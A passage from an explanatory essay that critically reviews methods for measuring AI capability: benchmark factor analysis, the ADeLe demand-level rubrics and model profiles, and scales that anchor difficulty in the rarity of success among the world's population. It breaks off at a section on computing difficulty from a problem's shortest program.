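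A reported horizon can exceed the human limit because a fitted curve continues beyond the longest task. Someone could extend the trend to 10,000 hours without any task of that length. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that difficulty will keep rising with human time at the same rate. If difficulty leveled off, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement could raise a system's horizon from 100 hours to 1,000, which would look like a large jump on the chart.

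When some AI systems solve a task and others fail, their results can replace human times and give the task a finite difficulty, even if no person can do it. But this scale is norm-referenced, meaning that its values depend on how a particular population performs, in this case the systems that took the test. If no system has solved the task either, its difficulty has to be derived from the task itself, for example from a written rubric of what it demands or a calculation of its difficulty in bits.

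## Splitting capability into dimensions

Human completion times and item response theory both place each item and each system at one point on a single line of difficulty. This works if systems that are better at one kind of task are also better at the others. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how it can fail otherwise. A system has four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item has demand levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0 for the same abilities.

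| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 | +1 |

The system will probably fail the item, even though it should succeed going by the averages, because the item needs level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. Its surplus in the third ability doesn't make up for that shortfall.

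The profile also suggests what would change the result. If the system's second ability rose to 4, it would have a roughly even chance of solving the item. If someone rewrote the item to need only level 1 of that ability, the system would probably solve it. The average ability of 2.25 isn't enough to predict this, because a system with abilities 1, 4, 2 and 2 has the same average but a much better chance on the original item.

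All this matters only if real systems have uneven profiles, and there is a lot of evidence that their scores rise and fall together.

### The case for a single factor

Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores on different tests correlate. Psychologists used it to derive the common factor *g* from people's test results. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains how to apply it to AI, with models in place of people and benchmark tasks in place of test questions, and adds that the analogy is mathematical rather than cognitive.

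The simplest version, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of the scores that accounts for the most variance between models. If all pairs of K benchmarks have the same correlation r, this first component accounts for a (1 + (K − 1)r)/K share of that variance. With five benchmarks, that is 20% if the scores are unrelated, 60% if r is 0.5, and 90% if r is 0.875.

The first such study of language models, by Burnell and colleagues in 2023, found three factors in the results of 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The three weren't independent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Ilić and Gignac then analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance.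 They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Newer analyses mostly give higher shares. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the largest factor accounts for almost 70% of the variance, though up to three factors were stronger than chance would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounts for 75% in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got 90% from 19 models on five benchmarks. In people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40–60%.

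A general factor that explains 75% of the variance in benchmark scores is very useful for ranking models, but it can still predict individual scores poorly. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, the factor leaves 25% of the variance unexplained. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so half of it remains, and predictions would typically be off by about 10 points. That is often more than the gap between two models that a company is choosing between.

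#### Where the correlations come from

In children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, even though they are different things. Krakauer's 19 models have the same problem, since they range from Llama 2 to the first reasoning models, and later models are better at nearly everything. When he removed a linear trend in release date from the scores, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. That share is still large, so time alone doesn't explain the general factor.

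The "fall" in Krakauer's title has much weaker support. He analysed scores on four benchmarks separately for each period. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models produce at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random, and usually much more. Krakauer says the small samples make his conclusions provisional. When he instead kept all the earlier models in the sample and added new ones one at a time, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

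He also removed the general factor from the five-benchmark scores. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, with a mean of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. But the arithmetic would produce this mean anyway, because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component. Once that component is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so the average correlation must be about −1/4. The pairs that stayed positive are more interesting. MATH and GPQA, which test hard mathematics and science, still correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and short programming tasks (0.53).

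*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used a far larger sample, with over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard of six benchmarks. It compared several possible structures by how closely each fitted the correlations between items and how well each predicted answers left out of the analysis. It measured prediction by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

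| Assumed structure | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| One general factor and six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| One general factor and six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The last structure fits best but predicts poorly, probably because it is flexible enough to fit noise. The fourth does well on both measures. If it is right, both sides of the debate have a point, because models differ in something general and each benchmark also measures something specific to it. The specific part could be a question format that some models handle better, rather than an ability. Many entries on the leaderboard were also variants of a few original models.

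#### What factor analysis can't find

Factor analysis can miss an ability that a task requires, because it finds only abilities that vary among those tested. Everyone who takes a driving test can see well enough to drive, for example, so eyesight explains none of the differences in their results. The ADeLe Team, as Zhou and some of his co-authors call themselves after their method, makes this objection in a 2026 essay. An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, produces no factor, but a factor appears when a new generation of models arrives and only some of them have the ability. The number of factors is thus norm-referenced, like the difficulty estimates of item response theory. It also depends on the choice of tests. An analysis by Epoch AI found two components, but used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

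The team also say it is inconsistent to believe both that language models have only one to three abilities and that their abilities are "jagged", or uneven. That goes too far, because a factor that explains 75% of the variance leaves plenty of room for unevenness. But they are right that a strong general factor doesn't show that every task needs the same abilities. Finding out whether a profile is worth the effort requires building one and testing whether it predicts anything that a single score doesn't.

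### Eighteen rubrics

Zhou and colleagues chose the dimensions in advance instead of extracting them from scores. For each one, they wrote a rubric, a page of instructions for judging how much of that ability an item requires. The scales are intended to be criterion-referenced, meaning an item's level depends on what it requires, not on which systems solve it. The preprint came out in March 2025, and *Nature* published the paper on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The figures below come from the preprint unless otherwise noted.

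| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention and scan; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
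| Extraneous demands (2) | Atypicality; volume |

Each rubric has levels from 0 to 5+, with three example items per level. Level 0 means the item doesn't need the ability, and 5+ means level 5 or anything above it. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 roughly correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. In a puzzle from child psychology, Sally puts her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might be level 4 for mind modelling but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

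The extraneous demands make an item harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the item, or something like it, has appeared on the internet or in textbooks, where a model could have memorised it. Volume increases with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so it resembles METR's measure of task length. It is included because length alone can make an item harder. For example, if an exercise of ten simple sums counts as correct only when all ten are right, a system that gets 95% of such sums right will complete it only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), although the exercise requires no better arithmetic than a single sum.

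A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess will be wrong. It is 75 for a question with four options and close to 100 for a good open question. Keeping it separate is sensible because designers often make a test harder by adding options, which changes the scores but not the ability the question requires.

### A language model as the rater

Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on subjects from chemistry to law school admissions. They call the result the ADeLe battery, for "annotated demand levels". Each item needed eighteen ratings, or 289,944 in total, which was too many for people, so they used GPT-4o. The model received one rubric and one item at a time, reasoned step by step and gave a whole-number rating from 0 to 5.

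To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 items, three to each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. Their agreement with each other before the discussion averaged 0.83, on an index where 0.7 generally counts as good. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 and was lowest for knowledge of applied sciences, at 0.75.

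The index can be high even when ratings differ noticeably. It is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the ratings to the variance of purely random ratings, which is 35/12 for six levels. An average of 0.86 therefore corresponds to a typical gap of nearly one level between GPT-4o and the human raters. That gap is large, because each level is supposed to be about ten times rarer among people than the one below. The raters also ran the study, so they may have understood the rubrics better than outsiders would.

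A more serious worry is that a model may misjudge items it can't solve. People have this problem too, and Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement among human raters to items beyond their expertise. Language models also helped to decide which items to keep. GPT-4o looked for items with wrong answer keys. A researcher reviewed 50 of those it rated most clearly wrong, and agreed on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was unsure about 62%. The researchers also dropped about 12% of the items because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed about whether an answer was correct. If models disagree more often about difficult items, this would have removed some of the items most needed at the top of the scale.

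The ratings are already useful for describing tests. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its items also make considerable demands on most of the other dimensions. The ADeLe Team give 14 benchmarks a validity score, which is the number of dimensions that a benchmark both is supposed to measure and does measure, divided by the number that meet either condition. SciBench scores highest, at 40%, and nine of the 14 score zero, partly because the standards are strict. A benchmark needs a good range of demand levels to count as measuring a dimension.

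### The profiles of fifteen models

Plotting a model's success rate against the items' level of natural science doesn't isolate its ability in science, because an item that needs little science may need a lot of mathematics. Items that need only one ability are very rare, so Zhou and colleagues compromise by counting an item at a given level of a scale only if none of its other demands is higher. For example, they count an item at level 2 for identifying relevant information if its other demands are all at 2 or below, but exclude it if it also needs level 5 of some kind of knowledge. They then fit a logistic curve to the success rates at each level, which gives one characteristic curve for each dimension.

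For Llama-3.1-405B and natural science, this leaves about 3,800 items. The model solved 62% of them, and its curve crosses one half at 4.3, so its ability is 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the test included each of the 699 level-5 items 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

The estimate also does not depend on other models, as it would in item response theory or the Epoch Capabilities Index. Someone can therefore work out a model's whole profile by running the battery on that model alone.

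The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Their overall accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an early OpenAI model, to 84% for o1. Larger models mostly did better in the knowledge dimensions, and small models trained to imitate larger ones had noticeably less knowledge. Reasoning models did better in logic and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also in identifying relevant information and in mind modelling. The mind modelling result is based on only about 300 items, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution about it.

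These patterns are a good reason not to rely on one factor. A small reasoning model and a large model without special training in reasoning can have similar averages for very different reasons. For example, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Llama-3.1-405B both solved about 70% of the battery.

Profiles can also settle some disputes about whether models can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published study, says that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another because the tests require different levels of ability. Researchers on both sides may therefore be reporting their results correctly.

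### Predicting success on new items

To test whether the demand levels also predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program, for each of the 15 models. It estimated the model's chance of success on an item from the item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. They compared it with two programs that work from the text of the question. One used the average of the words' embeddings, which are numerical codes. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the same task.

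They ran three tests. In the first, the new items came from tasks that the programs had seen in training. In the second, the researchers held back whole tasks, and in the third, whole benchmarks. The figures are AUROC averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
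| Llama, trained further | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Predicting from a model's average score would give 0.5 in every column, because the prediction is the same for every item. On familiar tasks, the demand levels predict no better than the Llama model, though training takes four seconds for each model instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. They predict better on unfamiliar material. They are also better calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities are closer to actual success rates. On new benchmarks, the average gap is 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the Llama model.

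The averages don't show that the method's advantage on new benchmarks nearly disappears for o1, the most accurate model in the study. Predictions from the demand levels score 0.71 for o1, compared with 0.70 for the Llama model's predictions, though they are still better calibrated. For GPT-4o, the scores are 0.83 and 0.74. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker result for o1 to a shortage of very hard items and of items with unusual combinations of demands. That may well be the reason, but until someone adds such items, the method predicts best for models that are no longer among the most capable.

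Some of the advantage in this comparison may also come from GPT-4o and not from the rubrics. GPT-4o read every question to set the demand levels, and it is a much more capable reader than an 8-billion-parameter model or a list of word codes. One test would be to have GPT-4o rate the difficulty of each question on a single scale and see how much the other 17 numbers add. In the study, six of the specific dimensions already predicted about as well as the full set.

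GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, even for the two programs that didn't use its ratings. Its predictability is therefore weak evidence that the ratings simply record what GPT-4o finds hard.

Microsoft says the predictions are about 88% accurate for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure seems to be the AUROC on familiar tasks, which is 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions are right. GPT-4o succeeded on 71% of items, so someone who always predicted success would be right 71% of the time and still have an AUROC of 0.5.

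### Profiles that stop at the human level

Capability can be split into dimensions and still be measured against humans. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities and combines the results into a percentage, with a well-educated adult at 100%.

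Here is a simplified version with three categories and invented numbers. Each score is the system's result as a percentage of the adult's, with a maximum of 100%.

| | Arithmetic | Vocabulary | Long-term memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system, measured | 100% | 100% | 40% | |
| First system, scored | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| Second system, measured | 1,000% | 300% | 40% | |
| Second system, scored | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% |

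The profile helps find gaps. It shows that both systems need better memory, which a total of 80% wouldn't reveal. But the cap hides all the progress from the first system to the second. Removing it wouldn't help much, since the second system would average 447% and its poor memory would hardly affect the result. Each category still has the problem of measuring above the human level.

Hendrycks and colleagues cap scores at the human level because they want to know whether AI can do everything an educated adult can. The cap is right for that question, since a thousandfold lead in arithmetic shouldn't make up for a failure to remember yesterday's conversation.

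The OECD's AI capability indicators also divide AI capability into several human abilities and put human performance at the top of each scale. Experts assign a system's levels, whereas Zhou and colleagues calculate its profile from test results. The ADeLe Team consider the OECD's approach less robust but simpler, and think it can complement their own, especially for policy makers. It also lets experts consider evidence that no benchmark covers. But two systems at the top of an OECD scale get the same level, however different they are. In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed another set of dimensions, which the ADeLe Team think also lacks general scales.

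The general scales have no such cap, but people shaped them in other ways. Their dimensions come from a list of 14 abilities based on human psychology, animal research and AI. Zhou and colleagues wanted terms that people would understand when applied to machines, and they considered some standard human ones, such as working memory and processing speed, not very informative about AI. If a machine has an ability that no human tradition has named, it will have no rubric, and the profile won't be able to explain the successes that result from it.

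The ADeLe Team write that the choice of dimensions isn't "that relevant" as long as researchers check how well the dimensions predict results. This is less reassuring for explanations than for predictions, because if several different sets of dimensions predict equally well, "it failed because it lacks mind modelling" is only one of several possible accounts of a failure. Demands in the battery also tend to rise together. Learning and abstraction, for example, has correlations above 0.8 with two other dimensions, so it is hard to tell which of the three caused a model to fail. Researchers could test an explanation by rewriting items so that only one demand changes, as in the example with the four abilities, and checking whether success changes as the profile predicts.

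### Above level 5

Zhou and colleagues say their scales don't saturate, since levels can in principle go up without limit. But the rubrics stop at 5+, because the researchers think people and models would struggle to tell more levels apart with a single rubric. Everything harder than level 5 therefore goes into the same group. If someone replaced the items in that group with much harder ones also rated 5+, the model's success rate there would fall, and so would its estimated ability. The protection against a changing mix of items works properly only below the top level.

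Some dimensions also have few items at high levels. In the ADeLe Team's plots, the group at level 5 contains 1,390 items for applied sciences, but 19 for attention and one for verbal expression. The researchers chose benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's level scored under 75%, but o1 still solved 84% of the battery.

Some of the ability estimates in the study are above 5, which can only come from extending the curve beyond the hardest items. Suppose a model solves 90% of items at level 3 and 80% at level 5. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at level 8.4, where the battery has no items. To constrain the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero by level 20 and give this assumption half the total weight in the fit. The assumption makes little difference to a weak model's estimated ability, but it strongly affects the estimate for a model that still solves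 most items at the top level.

They also intend the levels as a ratio scale, so that an item at level 6 makes twice the demand of one at level 3. They say that doubling the level halves the logarithm of the odds of success. But repeatedly halving a positive number never brings it to zero, so the odds would never fall to even, and the model's ability, as the study defines it, would be undefined. In the logistic curves they actually fit, the logarithm of the odds instead falls by the same amount with each level. These curves might support an interval scale if the levels are evenly spaced, but they don't show that level 6 is twice level 3.

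To extend the scales, Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, running from 5 to 10+, that raters would apply only to items at 5+. Old ratings would keep their meaning, and questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam could fill the new levels. If the new rubrics follow the pattern of the old ones, each level will need three example items, and raters will need to be able to tell a level 7 item from a level 8 item.

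## Anchoring the scale in the whole human population

Raters could tell a level 7 item from a level 8 item more easily if each level stood for something countable. Zhou and colleagues had a rule of thumb in mind for their rubrics, with each level ten times rarer than the last, starting from one person in ten at level 1. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Peter Romero and colleagues try to turn that rule into a definition. They still measure against people, but they use the whole world population instead of whichever experts or paid volunteers a benchmark's designers managed to recruit.

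### Levels as rarity

If a share p of the world's people would solve an item, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

The base B is the factor by which success gets rarer from one level to the next. With a base of 10, an item that one person in ten would solve is at level 1, and an item that one in 1,000 would solve is at level 3. With a base of 2, the second item would be at about level 10.

To fit the scale to data, Romero and colleagues use a slightly different version, p = √B × B^(−L), which puts every item half a level higher. An item that everybody solves is then at level 0.5.

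The main benefit would be making levels comparable across dimensions. Suppose a system has level 4 in logical reasoning and level 2 in mind modelling. With the rubrics alone, levels in the two dimensions may not be equally spaced, so the profile may only look uneven. If both scales are tied to p with a base of 10, the system matches what one person in 10,000 can do in logic and one in 100 can do in mind modelling. Groups of people can have profiles too. Romero and colleagues suggest that students who take international school tests may be above the world average in judging what they know and below it in everyday knowledge.

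### From a school test to the world

Nobody has given a test to a random sample of humanity, so p has to be estimated. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect items with known success rates for some group of people.
2. Rate each item's demands with the rubrics.
3. Ask language models what share of the world's population would solve the item, given the group's success rate and a description of the group.
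4. Convert that share into a level, with a provisional base of 10.
5. For each dimension, compare these levels with the rubric levels and work out which base fits best.

The items come from five sources. PISA and TIMSS are international school tests, ICAR is a free collection of reasoning tests, and UK Biobank is a health study that included a short test of reasoning. ReliabilityBench is the set of addition problems, anagrams and other questions from the 2024 study of 32 language models.

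| Source | People tested | Items |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-old students in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS | Fourth- and eighth-grade pupils in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR | Nearly 97,000 people in the main sample, mostly students, about 75% of them in the United States | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults, recruited between the ages of 40 and 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the United States and Britain | 401 |

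In one PISA item, students calculate a man's walking speed using a formula that relates his steps per minute to the length of his pace. In the PISA sample, 19% of students answered correctly. A language model receives the question, this success rate, and instructions to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen human in 2025 would answer correctly under similar exam conditions. The instructions list age, health, access to education, forgetting and cognitive decline as factors to consider. If the model estimates 10%, the item is at level 1.

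These sources include no small children, and almost all the adults they cover outside the United States and Britain come from ICAR. For most of the world's adults, the estimate therefore depends on the language model's information or assumptions about them.

### What the validation tests

Nobody knows the world's real success rates, so Romero and colleagues can't check the estimates directly and instead check a smaller extrapolation. They give a model the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and ask it to estimate the rate for the full sample, which they know. They did this with five models (GPT-5 Chat, GPT-4.1, Llama 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Grok 3) and 27 wordings of the prompt.

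The paper also reports what happens without a language model, when the subgroup's own success rate serves as the estimate for everyone:

| Test | Estimate | Average error | Correlation with the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | Five language models | 0.030–0.043 | 0.92–0.98 |
| ICAR | Subgroup's own rate | 0.068 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | Five language models | 0.121–0.164 | 0.53–0.71 |
| TIMSS | Subgroup's own rate | 0.129 | 0.83 |

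An error of 0.03 is three percentage points. On ICAR, the models roughly halved an error that was already small. The error was small partly because the full sample includes the subgroup. Women made up 66% of the main ICAR sample. If 60% of the women and 50% of the men solved an item, the rate for the whole sample would be 56.6%, so using the women's rate as the estimate would be off by only 3.4 points.

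On TIMSS, repeating the country's own rate gave a smaller average error than three of the five models, and a better correlation than any of them. Romero and colleagues attribute the models' weaker results to the variety of TIMSS items and countries, and expect better models to close the gap. But the unadjusted rates were applied to the same varied items and countries. The correlations may not be strictly comparable, because the 0.83 is an average over separate country samples, whereas the models' figures may pool all the countries. But the models' correlations are also lower when countries are considered separately. The paper sorts the countries into two clusters, with correlations of about 0.59 and 0.02.

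The first cluster is mostly Western and English-speaking. The second includes Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, but also Singapore, Korea and Finland. Romero and colleagues conclude that the method "degrades predictably as cultural distance increases". This goes further than their evidence supports, because they grouped the countries by how well the estimates worked and only then looked for what the countries had in common. Finland does not seem culturally distant from Ireland. Differences in curriculum, which the paper also mentions, seem a likelier explanation for Finland and Singapore.

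PISA falls between the other two tests, with errors of 0.087 to 0.112 and correlations of 0.76 to 0.83.

### From the sample to the world

The calibration extrapolates from the sample to the world, a much bigger step than the one tested in the validation, from part of a sample to the whole sample. *Global Universal Basic Skills* (Gust, Hanushek and Woessmann, 2023) linked national and international school tests to the PISA scale for 159 countries with 98% of the world's population, and estimated that at least two-thirds of the world's youth lack basic skills. The share was 24% in North America, 89% in South Asia and 94% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Extrapolating from North American students to the world would therefore mean lowering the share with basic skills from 76% to a third or less, an adjustment more than ten times the models' average error on ICAR.

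The size of such adjustments varies among the five models. The paper's calibration tables appear to compare each model's estimate of the world population's success rate with the success rate of the people who took the test. On ICAR, the average difference ranged from 17 points for DeepSeek v3.1 to 34 for Grok 3. On TIMSS, it was 9 points for DeepSeek v3.1 and 43 to 45 for the other four models.

Romero and colleagues treat these differences as errors and credit DeepSeek with good accuracy. But if the world would do worse than a sample of students, a correct estimate should differ from the sample's rate. By their measure, a model that merely repeated that rate would have no error. The tables do show that the models disagree. If both models estimated rates for the same TIMSS items, DeepSeek's estimates of the world's success rate differed from GPT-5 Chat's by at least 34 points on average.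 The two models had almost the same error in the validation on TIMSS.

Other studies also give reasons for caution. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models or model settings to judge the difficulty of exam questions with known student results. The rank correlation between the models' estimates and those results averaged 0.28, and the best model reached 0.44. Advanced models tended to overestimate the students, and their estimates agreed with one another more than with the data, so averaging several models may not remove their shared error. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), the newer GPT 5.4 also tended to rate reading and writing questions as easier than they were.

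Both tasks are harder than Romero and colleagues' task, in which the models start with one group's results and only have to adjust for a different population. Some direct evidence on that adjustment comes from *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026), which had ten models estimate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high-school exam. All ten underestimated difficulty, and always guessing the average would have produced a smaller error than any of them. For four of the models, the researchers also added the name of one of seven countries to the prompt. The estimates shifted only slightly, and inconsistently from model to model.

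*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses Romero's data but does not extrapolate to the whole human population, which it calls "too fragile for now". Instead, it constructs imaginary students from the international success rates on 183 TIMSS questions for eighth-graders. For instance, a student roughly in the top fifth solves every question that at least 20% of pupils solved, and fails the rest. The method of Zhou and colleagues then converts these answers into a profile. By this comparison, language models overtook good 13- and 14-year-olds between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of dimensions that the data covered. No real pupil fails questions in such a neat order, but the reference group has actually been tested.

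One can also build the scale from AI results first. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise on the Rosetta* starts with a scale fitted to models' scores on many benchmarks, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro has a capability of 2.54, and adds human groups as reference points. The positions of these groups come from published human baselines, so they are only as accurate as those baselines.

### The fitted bases

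If the rule of thumb were right, every dimension would have a base of 10. To find the actual bases, Romero and colleagues sort the items by dimension, counting an item under a dimension only if none of its other demands is higher. They average the estimated difficulty at each rubric level and fit a straight line through the averages. A slope of m gives a base of 10^m.

In the table, fit (R²) is the share of the variation in the averages that the line explains. The last column, calculated from the bases, gives the level at which only one person in eight billion would succeed.

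| Dimension | Base | Fit (R²) | One in eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 0.65 | Level 6.6 |
| Attention and scan | 17 | 0.86 | Level 8.0 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 0.64 | Level 12 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 0.77 | Level 14 |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.2 | 0.98 | Level 20 |
| Atypicality | 3.0 | 0.12 | Level 21 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 0.57 | Level 41 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 0.43 | Level 49 |
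| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 0.67 | Level 99 |

With a base of 32, each extra level of volume makes success 32 times rarer, so the human range tops out at a much lower level than the rule of thumb suggests. The evidence for this comes from short items. UK Biobank participants had two minutes for all 13 questions, whereas a level 5 item for volume should take a competent person at least 16 hours.

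The paper describes the last two dimensions in the table as having a base of about 1. If the base were exactly 1, the logarithm would be undefined, and as many people would succeed at a level 5 item as at a level 1 item. The formula still works for a base slightly above 1, but small errors in p produce large errors in the level. Changing an estimate of p from 50% to 40% moves an item by about a tenth of a level at base 10, and by almost a whole level at base 1.26. The language models' estimates for the world differ by more than that.

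Romero and colleagues infer that the higher-level comprehension and spatial items are too easy for their levels. They suggest moving these items to lower levels and finding harder ones for levels 4 and 5. Another possibility is that these rubrics describe something largely unrelated to what people find hard. Noise in the ratings would also flatten the fitted line. If noise halved a true slope of 1, a base of 10 would look like 3.2.

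For mind modelling and social cognition, the slope is negative, which would mean that items become easier for people as they demand more understanding of other minds. Romero and colleagues think the likely cause is a shortage of items at levels 3 and 4, and leave the dimension out of their table of bases.

If the intercept for knowledge is on the same scale as the levels, the lines also imply success rates that look much too low. Only about 10% of the world's population would solve a typical level 1 question, which needs elementary-school knowledge, and about 0.4% would solve a level 3 question, which needs high-school knowledge. One possible reason is that the fit averages logarithms, so a few estimates close to zero can greatly lower the fitted rate for a whole level.

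The paper is also not entirely clear about what the bases describe. They are supposed to measure how quickly tasks get harder for people, yet the paper explains the difference between volume and comprehension by what is hard "for a transformer model", the type of network behind today's language models. If the estimates partly reflect what is hard for models, that explanation might be accurate in a way Romero and colleagues did not intend, because the bases would not measure human difficulty alone.

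### The charge of circularity

Romero and colleagues argue that people can set a scale and then be measured on it without circularity. For example, we could take the average length of the world's feet as a unit and use it to measure individual feet, and then everything else. They compare their choice of population to the choice of reference for the metre or the degree Celsius, which matters little as long as everyone uses the same one.

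This answers the objection as it applies to the unit. The world population keeps changing, and better schooling would raise p even if the item stayed the same. But researchers could fix the year at 2025 and keep a set of calibrated items, much as people once kept copies of a standard metre bar.

The comparison with feet is weaker for extending the scale, because people who solve one hard item are more likely to solve another. A building is longer than any foot, but anyone can measure it in feet by laying the same ruler down repeatedly. Levels of difficulty would add up in a similar way if success on one item were independent of success on another. Two level 2 items, each solved by 1% of people, would then make a level 4 task, because only 0.01% would solve both. If the same 1% solved both, the combined task would still be at level 2.

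The reply doesn't address another circularity. Language models estimate how people would perform, and these estimates set the scale on which researchers then measure language models. The scale could still be accurate, but checking it would require measured success rates from people whose performance the models would otherwise have to estimate. Testing even a few hundred adults in each of several countries outside the existing samples would be a better check than using another subgroup of ICAR.

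### Where the population runs out

Romero (2026) presented the same approach in a talk called *Measuring Above-Human Intelligence*. The title is fair in one sense, because "human level" as usually meant would be somewhere near the bottom of the scale. At base 10, an item that half the world can solve is at level 0.3, so more than nine levels separate the typical person from the best person alive.

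The scale still has an upper limit, because the smallest nonzero share of the world's roughly eight billion people is one in eight billion. That is level 9.9 at base 10 and level 6.6 at base 32, or 10.4 and 7.1 with the half-level shift in the fitted version. The formula gives level 12 at base 10 for a p of one in a trillion, but no count of living people could confirm it. Including everyone who has ever lived, perhaps 100 billion people, would add only about one level at base 10. If nobody can solve an item, p is zero and the level is infinite, however close people come to solving it.

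Sampling reaches its limit much earlier. If all 168,415 people in the UK Biobank sample had failed an item, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one person in 56,000 could solve it, which puts the item above level 4.7 at base 10. Guessing is a problem at even lower levels. All the ICAR and UK Biobank items are multiple-choice, and on a question with four options, p will rarely fall far below 25%, or level 0.6, unless researchers subtract lucky guesses.

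For very rare abilities, counting the people who have them would be more practical. If 400 mathematicians could prove a certain theorem, the proof would be at level 7.3. The name of the baker in a village of 400 people would also be at level 7.3, because almost nobody else knows it. The value of p measures only how rare success is, so someone still has to read the item to find out why it is rare. The rubrics help with this by separating knowledge from reasoning, and a rater would see at once that the baker's name needs no reasoning.

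If no human succeeds at level 12 tasks, a rubric could still describe them and a rater could still assign tasks to that level. But the size of the step from level 11 to level 12 could only be extrapolated from levels at which people still succeed.

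## Computing difficulty from the problem itself

A difficulty scale based on how many people succeed stops at problems that only one person in eight billion can solve. Algorithmic information theory, the mathematics behind Hernández-Orallo's early tests, offers a measure that needs no test-takers because it is based on the shortest program that solves the problem. People who make up a puzzle usually know a solution, so they can estimate the puzzle's difficulty before any person or system has tried it.

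### The shortest program

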